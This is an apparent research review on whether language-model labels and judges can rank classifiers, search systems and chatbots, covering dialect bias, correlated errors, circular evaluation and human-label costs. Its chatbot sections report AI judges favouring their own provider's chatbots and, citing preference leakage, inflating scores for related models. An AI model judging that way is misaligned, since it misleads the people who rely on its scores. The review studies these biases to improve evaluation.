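When the annotating model also competes in the ranking as a classifier, with the same prompt, it will match nearly all its own labels and come first. A classifier trained on those labels has the next largest advantage, because it learns the annotating model's regular mistakes. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes the same problem for chatbots, where a judge gives inflated scores to a student model trained on data written by a language model related to the judge.

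Search developers have begun to build language-model judges into the systems those judges evaluate. In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire describes how this can distort rankings. Researchers first confirm that a judge ranks the current systems as people do. Developers then find the judge's scores useful for reordering results or selecting training data. Soon most systems contain something like the judge, and the leaderboard ranks them by how closely they imitate it. The original check no longer applies, because it covered only systems built without the judge. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-search method, which guarantees BM25 a perfect score.

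Dietz and colleagues measured the effect on 60 search systems from TREC's 2024 evaluation. They used UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade how relevant each passage is to a query. Tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one was 0.84 for the systems as submitted. The researchers then reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and ranked the systems again. Tau fell to 0.63 overall and was 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones.

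This is an extreme test, because the reordering used the same grades that later produced the scores. A developer would normally have only an approximation of those grades. But one of the original 60 systems contained a language model evaluator, and that system scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with human grades.

Reordering by UMBRELA's grades also improved the systems by human judgment, which makes the problem hard to notice. Similarly, a classifier trained on model labels may be good and still rank too high. Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one language model for evaluation and keeping it out of every system, but they warn that different models learn from overlapping text, so some of the bias may remain.

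### Dialects and target groups

Models from different families can make the same mistakes if they misread the same kind of writing. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech data sets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers assigned tweets in African American English to classes such as "hate" or "offensive" more often than tweets in Standard American English, and wrongly flagged more of them.

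Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the language models flag tweets in African American English even more. In an earlier experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019), however, human annotators who knew that a tweet was in this dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A fix that works for human annotators can therefore make the problem worse when language models do the labeling.

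Changing to another model may not help either. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both dialects, keeping the content the same, and had 19 models from nine organisations label each version as toxic or not. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the African American English version toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. Twenty invented messages are a small sample, but the models were recent, including GPT-5, and nearly all erred in the same direction. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) is slightly more encouraging, since dialect changed the hate speech labels of larger models less than those of smaller ones.

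Such a bias distorts a ranking when only some of the classifiers share it. If a fraction $q$ of the labels in a group of comments are right, and the label errors are otherwise unrelated to the classifiers' mistakes, a classifier's measured lead in that group is its true lead multiplied by $2q - 1$. In the invented example below, classifier A handles African American English (AAE) well, and classifier B is slightly better on everything else.

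| | Comments | Correct labels | A correct | B correct | A's true lead | A's measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE comments | 200 | 65% | 180 | 140 | 40 | 12 |
| Other comments | 800 | 95% | 704 | 724 | −20 | −18 |
| All comments | 1,000 | 89% | 884 | 864 | 20 | −6 |

The labels are better than chance in both groups and 89% accurate overall, but they rank B first. They remove most of A's measured advantage on AAE comments but little of its measured disadvantage on the rest. If B also flags the same harmless AAE comments as the annotating model, perhaps because both react to the same words, A falls further behind. Comments that are hard for other reasons, such as sarcasm, can also reverse the order when one classifier is better on them and another is better on the easy ones.

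There is some direct evidence that annotating models and ordinary classifiers make the same kind of error. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets dense in African American English, it used labels from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. GPT models and models based on BERT, a much smaller language model that developers often train into classifiers, wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in African American English as in General American English. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, the rate of false alarms was 25% in General American English and 60% in African American English. Scoring with a GPT model's labels would probably count many of SpanEmo's false alarms as correct and penalise a classifier that avoided them.

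The people who wrote the human labels may have had the same bias about dialect, so we can't assume the human order is neutral. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) tested classifiers trained on five sets of tweets that were then in common use. Every classifier predicted abuse more often for tweets in African American English. If human and model labels share a bias, they may agree on a ranking that favours a biased classifier, and tau would be very high.

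Language models can also have different biases from human annotators and from each other. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, told language models to answer as particular kinds of people and found that their biases differed significantly from those of human annotators. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, which tested three small open models, Zephyr labelled 73% of offensive posts as harmless, while Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of the posts that were not hate speech. Zephyr's labels would favour a classifier that rarely flags anything, and Mistral's would favour one that flags a lot. Scoring the classifiers separately on each dialect or target group, as well as overall, at least shows whether the ranking depends on the group.

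### Do several annotating models help?

Taking the majority label of several annotating models removes most independent errors, but not a mistake that most of the models make.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the votes are. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli calls the models judges, but they labelled inputs, as annotating models do. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority served as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ models is worth is

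$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Here $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. On the main data set it was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority label was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority label of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. On two further data sets, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When the models all agreed, their label was wrong 9% of the time.

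Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60. A smaller panel with one model per company was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped.

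Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers. But among pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. People seem to label more independently. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each pair, and these were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the data set.

The study didn't rank any classifiers, but its result is discouraging for rankings. The label errors that remain after a vote are those that most models make, and a classifier is more likely to share these than errors peculiar to one model. In the example of A and B at the start, suppose a vote corrected only the labels of comments that both classifiers had right. The labels would be more accurate, but both scores would rise by the same amount, so B would still wrongly lead by 2 points.

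A researcher without human labels can't tell which model annotates best, so a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad one. It can also make a ranking steadier. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates judges over the items so that one judge's harshness and another's leniency cancel out. At the same cost, its top-ranked model matched the full panel's choice more often. But the test used the full panel as the standard, so it can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. The dialect bias Törnberg reported would push the labels the same way in 18 of 19 models.

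### Ranking classifiers without any labels

Independence is so valuable that, with enough of it, no answer key is necessary. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, showed how to rank two-class classifiers from their predictions alone. They code the predictions as +1 and −1 and compute the covariance of each pair of classifiers, which measures how far the two agree beyond chance. If all the classifiers' errors are independent of one another, the covariance of classifiers $i$ and $j$ is

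$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1 - b^2)$$

where $\pi$ is a classifier's balanced accuracy and $b$ is the share of positive items minus the share of negative ones. Good classifiers agree with each other because both tend to be right, so the one that agrees most strongly with the others is the best. With three classifiers, solving for each one is simple, because

$$(2\pi_1 - 1)^2(1 - b^2) = \frac{q_{12}\,q_{13}}{q_{23}}$$

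With more classifiers, the method corrects the diagonal of the covariance matrix and then takes the leading eigenvector. This is the list of numbers, one per classifier, whose pairwise products best reproduce the covariances, and sorting it ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy. The only other requirement is that most of the classifiers are better than chance, since otherwise the ranking could be reversed.

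In simulations with 100 independent classifiers and 600 unlabelled items, the method ranked the best classifier first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

Shared mistakes can reverse the order, as in this invented example with three classifiers. Half of the items are positive, and each classifier makes equally many mistakes on each class. P's mistakes are independent of Q's and R's in every column. In the last column, Q and R are wrong together on 12% of items, instead of the 6% expected if their mistakes were independent.

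| | Independent errors | Q and R share extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q agree | 74% | 74% |
| P and R agree | 66% | 66% |
| Q and R agree | 62% | 74% |
| Estimate for P (truly 90%) | 90% | 78% |
| Estimate for Q (truly 80%) | 80% | 92% |
| Estimate for R (truly 70%) | 70% | 78% |

No classifier has become better or worse, but Q now ranks first, and P, the best classifier, ties with R. The method gives Q and R higher scores for agreeing with each other, although much of their agreement is on wrong answers.

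Parisi and colleagues tried the method on 17 real data sets with 33 standard classifiers. The errors were close to independent on some data sets, but on others, including ENRON and LASTFM, many classifiers made identical mistakes. When errors are not independent, one list of numbers can fail to reproduce all the covariances. A researcher can check for this without any labels by treating the annotating model as one more classifier in the matrix.

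One list can fit perfectly and still rank the classifiers in the wrong order. Parisi and colleagues also analysed a "cartel", a group of classifiers that all target the same wrong set of answers. When other classifiers target the true answers, the cartel disrupts the simple pattern and may be detectable. But if the annotating model and all the classifiers favour the same wrong answers, and differ from those answers only by independent errors, one list fits perfectly again. It then ranks the classifiers by how closely they follow the shared mistakes, which can't be detected from their predictions without labels from outside the group.

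## What do tests on real systems show?

A direct test would score several trained classifiers on the same texts, first with human labels and then with a language model's labels, and compare the two rankings. Such tests are very hard to find. Most evidence from real systems concerns search engines and chatbots, and the closest studies of classifiers each omit an essential part of this test.

### Classifiers

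Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, used six language models as classifiers, with instructions but no training. Each model classified 200 real texts per data set. The same models also wrote artificial test sets from a task description and a few real examples, and the researchers compared the classifiers' rankings on the real and artificial texts.

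Two of the data sets are for intent detection, which means sorting requests by what the user wants. SNIPS has 7 intents, and ATIS, a set of questions about flights, has 17. When the classifiers were ranked by F1, the rankings from nine of the 12 artificial test sets had a Spearman's rho of 0.94 with the ranking from the real one. With six classifiers and no ties, a rho of 0.94 means that only two adjacent classifiers swapped places. Fourteen of the 15 pairs kept their order, so tau is 0.87. The other three artificial test sets had rhos of 0.90, 0.83 and 0.77.

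The F1 scores themselves were far off on ATIS, with mean squared differences between 0.04 and 0.12, which correspond to typical errors of about 20 to 35 points. Another task, entity recognition, involves finding names in a text and identifying the type of each. On texts about politics, scored with partial credit for inexact matches, the typical errors were mostly smaller, at about 10 to 22 points, but the rankings were less accurate, with rho ranging from 0.09 to 0.71. Errors change a ranking when they differ enough between classifiers, so large errors that shift every score by a similar amount can do less harm than smaller, uneven ones.

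Some models also did better on texts they had written. On ATIS, GPT-4o's F1 relative to the average classifier was 11 points higher on its own test set than on the other models' sets, and GPT-4o mini's was 14 points higher. Over all six data sets, the average advantage was 3.3 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 points for GPT-4o mini, which casts doubt on Maheshwari and colleagues' conclusion that only smaller models have this bias.

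These results can't isolate the effect of model labels, because the texts were artificial too. The classifiers were also general-purpose models rather than models trained for the task.

Classifiers can rank differently on different texts even when the same person labels all of them. In *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026) describe a chatbot they built for a French university course on database design. They compared four ways of detecting the kind of answer a question needs, such as a definition or a comparison. One used keyword rules, and the other three used free language models. The instructor wrote 96 test questions and labelled 195 real ones that the researchers later collected from 24 students.

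| Detector | F1 for intent, instructor's questions | F1 for intent, students' questions | F1 for intent and concept, instructor's questions | F1 for intent and concept, students' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Small | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| OpenRouter's free models | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

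On intent alone, three of the six pairs of detectors kept their order, so tau was 0. Some of the reordering may be due to chance, because the rules' lead over Gemini on the instructor's questions wasn't statistically significant, and neither was OpenRouter's lead over the rules on the students' questions. There is stronger evidence that Mistral Small and the rules changed places when a detector also had to name the right course concept. Mistral Small was then significantly better than the rules on the instructor's questions and significantly worse on the students'.

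A likely reason is that 19% of the students' messages were off-topic, social or follow-ups, while the instructor's set had none. The rules gave no answer to 133 of the 195 messages, which was correct for 37 of them because they were off-topic or social. Mistral Small always gave an answer. No language model supplied reference labels here, so the example concerns invented test questions rather than model labels.

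*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier Predictions* (Tsymbalov, 2025) tests whether language models can take over the routine checking of a trained classifier's predictions. The classifier sorts Russian messages to a company's support chat into about 250 intents. The test data contain 18,000 yes-or-no checks and 12,000 choices among the classifier's five most likely classes, all with expert labels. A language model passes if it matches the experts at least as well as the company's regular annotators do. The study compares annotators and uses only one classifier, so it doesn't test whether a language model's labels can rank classifiers.

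The second format would also be unreliable for ranking classifiers, because its options come from one classifier's list, plus "unknown". Another classifier that picked the right class from outside that list would get no credit.

There is very little direct evidence on trained classifiers. In the closest test, Dorner and colleagues ranked ten language models on exam questions using another model's answers as the key, which changed the order a great deal. Piot and colleagues reported high taus, but for artificial classifiers. People who expect model labels to rank trained classifiers well are mostly reasoning from other fields.

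### Search systems

Search has by far the most evidence, much of it from one tool. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) released a free version of a labelling method from Microsoft's Bing. The method gives a language model a query and a passage, and asks it to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. The model then grades the passage from 0, for unrelated, to 3, for entirely about the query and answering it exactly. The model isn't told which system found the passage, and the same grade counts for every system that returned it. It is therefore an annotating model, not a judge, so these results are more relevant to classifiers than the results for chatbots are.

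Farzi and Dietz ran the same prompt with four other models and compared their results with GPT-4o's original ones on three TREC collections. Human assessors had graded 9,260 passages for 43 queries in the 2019 collection, 11,386 for 54 queries in 2020, and 4,423 for 25 queries in 2023. For the kappas below, grades 2 and 3 count as relevant and the rest as not relevant.

| Annotating model | Kappa, 2019 (36 systems) | Tau, 2019 | Kappa, 2020 (59 systems) | Tau, 2020 | Kappa, 2023 (35 systems) | Tau, 2023 |
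|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.893 | 0.45 | 0.943 | 0.42 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.52 | 0.898 | 0.43 | 0.940 | 0.37 | 0.929 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 0.869 | 0.34 | 0.911 | 0.39 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 0.894 | 0.19 | 0.870 | 0.32 | 0.931 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.29 | 0.862 | 0.23 | 0.717 | 0.21 | 0.868 |

Most of these taus are close to 0.9, and even small models often do well. A large exception is FLAN-T5-large in 2020, whose labels reversed the order of about 242 of the 1,711 pairs of systems, compared with about 49 for GPT-4o's labels.

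FLAN-T5-large's better results in the other two years make more sense given its kappa, which was near zero on the four grades but between 0.21 and 0.29 on two grades. The model could apparently tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones to some extent, but it used the scale differently from the assessors.

In one of Farzi and Dietz's tests, Llama 3 8B's tau for 2019 was 0.786 with a simpler prompt instead of 0.894, which means about 67 reversed pairs instead of 33. This suggests that small changes to the prompt can matter, although Farzi and Dietz conclude that they made no noticeable difference. The model's kappa on the four grades was 0.108 with both prompts, so someone who compared only the kappas would have had no reason to prefer either prompt.

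#### Can model grades replace human ones?

In 2024, TREC used UMBRELA for its track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for passages and write an answer from them. Upadhyay and colleagues compared how 77 submissions from 19 teams ranked under human grades, model grades and mixtures of the two. The rankings from UMBRELA's grades correlated highly with those from fully human grades, and the correlation was no higher when people graded with a model's help. The researchers concluded that model grades could replace human ones for measuring how well whole systems perform.

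There are good reasons to use UMBRELA's grades. Human grading for a large TREC campaign can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Human assessors also disagree about relevance, and rankings based on different assessors match each other about as well as UMBRELA's rankings match human ones. The model might have memorised the 2019 and 2020 grades in training, since they have been public for years, but tau was about as high on the 2023 collection, the newest of the three.

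Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject the conclusion in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. One of their concerns is the top of the leaderboard, where researchers look for progress. A high overall tau guarantees very little about the order of the top systems. With 77 systems, only 45 of the 2,926 pairs are between systems in the top ten. If model grades reversed the top ten and got every other pair right, tau would still be 0.97.

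They also warn of circularity. For example, tau fell sharply when Dietz and colleagues reordered search results by UMBRELA's own grades. Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects to simply prompting a model for the grades because this puts a ceiling on performance, but accepts other uses of language models in relevance assessment.

The two sides want the grades for partly different purposes. The defenders have good evidence that the grades can sort a batch of finished systems into strong and weak. The case is weaker for a leaderboard that developers will use for years to find out whether a new system beats the current best, because high correlation among existing systems is little evidence that the grades will be accurate for systems that are better than all of them or that have the grader built in.

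#### Newer search systems

Results from TREC 2025 are much less favourable. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade the answers that systems wrote for three tasks. The models read each system's own output, so they were judges rather than annotating models. The researchers also tried a formula that combined keyword matches, overlap with the question and length, without using a language model.

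| Task | Systems | Topics with reference scores | Tau (tau-AP), formula | Tau (tau-AP), Llama 3.1 70B | Tau (tau-AP), Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN, help with assessing news articles | 28 | 30 | 0.53 (0.27) | 0.40 (0.34) | 0.43 (0.36) |
| RAG, answers with citations | 51 | 22 | 0.26 (0.08) | 0.49 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.33) |
| RAGTIME, coverage of key facts | 59 | 16 | 0.38 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.47) | 0.67 (0.44) |

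On the first two tasks, the language models put only 70–75% of pairs in the reference order. On DRAGUN, the formula had a higher tau than either language model but a lower tau-AP. Tau-AP was below tau in every case, which suggests that the errors were concentrated near the top of the ranking, as Clarke and Dietz feared.

RAGTIME's higher taus aren't reassuring, because its reference scores came from Llama 3.3 70B, so the taus measure how well one language model predicts another. Even closely related models didn't agree especially well. Farzi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 check whether citations supported the sentences they were attached to, using the prompt behind the official Llama 3.3 scores, and tau was 0.47. They attribute the difference to the change of version and a different way of combining the checks.

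It isn't clear why tau was so much lower than the 0.9 measured on the older collections. A single grade from 0 to 3 may be too crude for long answers when the reference scores depend on specific facts. Both language models date from 2024, and stronger ones might do better. The small number of topics is unlikely to be the main reason, since four of the five models had a tau above 0.9 on the 2023 collection, which had only 25 queries.

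### Chatbots

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had judges rank 63 chatbots by their answers to 500 difficult requests. They compared these rankings with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

The researchers tested 48 judge set-ups. Eight were reward models, which developers train to give an answer a number for its quality. The other 40 combined ten language models with four ways of asking:

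- a score from 0 to 100
- a rating from "very bad" to "very good"
- a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score
- a comparison with an answer from an older GPT-4 model

The best set-up was Qwen2.5 72B with verbal ratings, which had a tau of 0.83, meaning it put about 11 in 12 pairs in the same order as humans did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters came next at 0.82, slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 0.81. These figures are a little high because the researchers listed each model's best result from several ways of asking and of combining the scores. The way of asking mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

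Visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on requests other than the 500 in the test, so the study could not measure how often judges and voters agreed on individual requests. It instead compared each judge's tau with its accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test in which judges pick the better of two answers. Judges with higher accuracy did not always have a higher tau.

#### Decisiveness and system bias

Gera and colleagues found two properties of judges that are associated with a high or low tau. Both are measured by comparing win rates, meaning how often one chatbot's answer beats another's.

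The first, decisiveness, is how far a judge exaggerates people's preferences. When people preferred one chatbot over another about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to pick the same one more than 90% of the time. Exaggeration alone doesn't change the chatbots' ranking, and it can even help, because a wider gap is easier to detect with few answers.

The second, system bias, is a tendency to overrate or underrate a particular chatbot. For chatbot $a$, it is

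$$B_a = \text{average over } b \text{ of } \left(w^{\text{judge}}_{ab} - w^{\text{human}}_{ab}\right)$$

where $w_{ab}$ is $a$'s win rate against chatbot $b$. A decisive judge automatically overrates strong chatbots and underrates weak ones by this formula, so the researchers first adjusted the human win rates for the judge's decisiveness. What remains can change the order. Most judges overrated a chatbot called Athene-70B, often enough to put it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human order, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

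Across judges, tau had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with how much system bias varied between chatbots. Decisiveness and this variation in bias were almost unrelated, so a decisive judge can still be unfair.

#### Votes and verdicts on the same contests

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim had judges decide Chatbot Arena contests that people had voted on, so kappa and tau come from the same data. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the verdicts used in the results. Their main hypothesis was that judges would disagree with voters on many single contests (median kappa below 0.6) but would still rank nine chatbots much as voters did (median tau above 0.8).

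Five judges decided 4,000 contests, covering 33 of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots. Each judge saw every contest twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the result was a tie unless the judge picked the same winner both times. Han and Kim then ranked the chatbots by Bradley–Terry strength, a number chosen so that the difference between two chatbots' strengths predicts how often one beats the other.

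The "clear verdicts" below are a judge's statistically significant verdicts on the 23 pairs where voters also had a significant preference. The last column shows how much more a judge favoured its own provider's chatbots than voters did, compared with the same difference for other providers' chatbots. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Clear verdicts that match the voters | Own-provider preference |
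|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | +0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | −0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | +0.19 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 | |

The median kappa was 0.22, low enough to fit the hypothesis, but the median tau was only 0.67, below the required 0.8. Without GPT-6 Luna, the median tau would have been 0.78, which is still too low. The majority vote of all five judges did worse than either of the two best judges alone.

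The kappas slightly understate how good the judges were. Han and Kim kept only contests in which the voter had chosen a winner, so whenever a judge called a tie, it counted as a disagreement. The judges called ties in 12–22% of contests. Each contest also had only one voter, whose taste may have been unusual.

The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they didn't test this. A low tau here means a judge disagreed with Arena voters, who aren't always right. GPT-6 Luna might have done poorly because its reasoning was turned off, although Haiku also ran without reasoning.

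Han and Kim also departed from the registered plan. They dropped a sixth judge after seeing the Claude results, saying they hadn't opened the account needed to run it. They also changed the rule for the majority vote, which none of their hypotheses used, and skipped one of their planned baseline methods.

#### What a second judge added

People without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, the three cheap judges. On average, 80% of a single judge's clear verdicts matched the voters. When two judges gave the same clear verdict, it matched the voters 90% of the time.

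All of that improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite gave the same verdicts on all 23 pairs of chatbots, and 22 were right, so combining them did no better than using either alone. Luna alone gave 14 verdicts, of which seven were right. When Luna was combined with either of the other two, they agreed on eight verdicts, of which seven were right, but the other 15 pairs were left without a verdict.

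Agreement between two judges therefore can't show whether both are good or one is unreliable and happens to agree. In a separate analysis by the Arena team, which Han and Kim cite, the voter agreed with only 60.6% of the twelve judges' unanimous verdicts.

Collecting more verdicts helped only with a good judge. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs in which people chose one chatbot at least 60% of the time. With just 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked the voters' favourite on 22 pairs. On 8 pairs, it took samples of 50 or more human votes to identify the favourite reliably, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet did not reliably pick the favourite on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

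The judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same contests. All three cheap judges picked the answer that the voter had rejected in 15.8% of the contests where none of them had a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected from independent errors. Kohli found a similar pattern in models that labelled sentence pairs, but had a hundred human labels for each pair. Here each contest had only one vote, so a voter who preferred the worse answer would make every judge that picked the better one look wrong. Han and Kim therefore don't treat the 15.8% figure as proof that the judges share a bias.

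#### Random or systematic errors?

A low tau could come from noise in a judge's verdicts or from a consistent preference for certain chatbots. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones, but with the disagreements scattered at random. Every real judge's tau, even Luna's, fell within the range that covered 95% of the simulations, so Han and Kim couldn't distinguish the two explanations using tau over nine chatbots.

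Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's chatbots more than voters did. Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, for example, while voters ranked it seventh. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, rated the company's chatbots lower than voters did, and Luna, from OpenAI, strongly favoured Anthropic's chatbots. Avoiding judges from the same company as a chatbot would therefore not have removed the bias. All five judges also rated the chatbots from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did, so a vote among these judges could not have corrected that bias.

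### What raises tau, and what carries over to classifiers

Differences in the systems being ranked, rather than in the labels, probably explain some of the difference in tau between these studies. TREC collections mix old keyword search with modern systems, and many of those pairs are easy to order. JuStRank also has many chatbots of different strengths. Han and Kim had only nine systems, and the votes showed no significant preference for 10 of the 33 pairs. A developer choosing among a few good classifiers is closer to Han and Kim's situation, so a tau of 0.9 from a large search collection is a poor guide to what to expect.

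Annotating models cannot directly show the own-provider preferences in Han and Kim's results, because they are not given the classifiers' predictions. The closest equivalent arises when a classifier has been trained on the annotating model's labels. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) warns that such classifiers may make "correlated but unobservable errors", and scoring them with labels from the same model would hide those errors.

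Rankings of search systems and chatbots are partly protected from a language model judge that is generally strict or lenient, because search systems all fill the same number of top places and every chatbot contest compares two answers. Rankings of classifiers don't have this protection when the classifiers flag different numbers of comments.

The finding that good judges needed fewer verdicts than people may partly apply to ranking classifiers. An annotating model that labels more consistently than a single person could distinguish between classifiers using fewer comments. The advantage should be smaller when the human label is a majority vote, because voting removes much of the noise in individual labels. Consistency also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistakes as one of the classifiers.

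No level of agreement on individual items seems to guarantee a good ranking in all these fields. Llama 3 8B's grades ranked search systems far better than Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts ranked chatbots, despite a lower kappa on the four relevance grades. Among Han and Kim's five judges, a higher kappa went with an equal or higher tau, but among the models that graded search passages it often didn't. A minimum kappa borrowed from either field would be arbitrary for classifiers, because their ranking depends on the labels of the comments on which the classifiers disagree.

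## How many human labels does it take to check or correct a ranking?

Because only the texts on which classifiers disagree affect their order by accuracy, people need to label only those texts to check it.

In an invented example, classifiers A and B sort 2,000 comments and disagree on 160. The model labels match A on 72 of these and B on 88, so B seems to lead by 0.8 points. People then label the same 160 comments and agree with A on 95 and B on 65, which puts A ahead by 30 comments, or 1.5 points. If the classifiers were equally good, the lead would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √160, or about 12.6 comments. A's lead is 2.4 times that (z = 2.4), and chance would produce a lead this large less than 2% of the time.

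At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid their crowd workers, 160 labels cost about $13 and 2,000 cost about $166. Someone who only wants the order on this test set can stop sooner, because B can't catch up once people have agreed with A on 81 comments. If people label the comments in random order, reaching that point takes about 136 labels on average. The labellers shouldn't see the predictions or the model labels.

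The number of labels a pair needs depends on how lopsided the disagreements are. The table gives the number of disagreement items people must label to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level.

| Share of disagreement items on which the better classifier is right | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 20 |
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |

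For a pair in the last row, finding out which classifier is better is often not worth the effort. If the two disagree on 8% of comments, the better one leads by only 0.8 points.

Before people used language models to write labels, *I Am Going MAD* (2020) proposed comparing image classifiers with very few human labels by using the classifiers to expose each other's mistakes.

### More classifiers

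With more than two classifiers, people have to label every item on which any two of them disagree. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared sets of four or eight classifiers on nine data sets, for a total of 108 comparisons. On average, the classifiers disagreed on 21% of the test items, with a range of 14% to 37% across data sets. Labelling those items identified the most accurate classifier in every comparison.

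The share of comments on which at least two classifiers disagree grows with the number of classifiers. Suppose each classifier departs from a common set of predictions on its own random 5% of comments. Two classifiers then disagree on 9.5% of comments, but five disagree somewhere on 23% and 20 on 64%. Real classifiers tend to depart on the same hard comments, so the share should grow more slowly. Still, ranking 20 classifiers in full could mean labelling most of the test set, while finding the best of three or four leaders takes far fewer labels.

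Comparing more pairs also makes it more likely that some lead will look significant by chance. Five classifiers make ten pairs, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, which requires a z of 2.8. At that threshold, A's lead over B would no longer be significant.

### Scores other than accuracy

Labeling only the items on which two classifiers disagree is not enough to rank them by F1, because F1 also depends on how many positives, such as hateful comments, both classifiers caught or missed. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them positive. Classifier D flags six items, and classifier E flags three of the same six. Only one of the three items that D alone flags is positive, so E is more accurate whatever the other labels are. But the F1 order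 depends on how many of the other three positives both classifiers flag.

| Location of the other three positives | F1 of D | F1 of E |
|---|---|---|
| Items that both classifiers flag | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Items that neither classifier flags | 0.20 | 0 |

If two classifiers flag the same number of items, human labels on the items where they disagree are enough to show which has the higher F1, but not by how much. For balanced accuracy, people also need to know how many items in the whole test set are positive.

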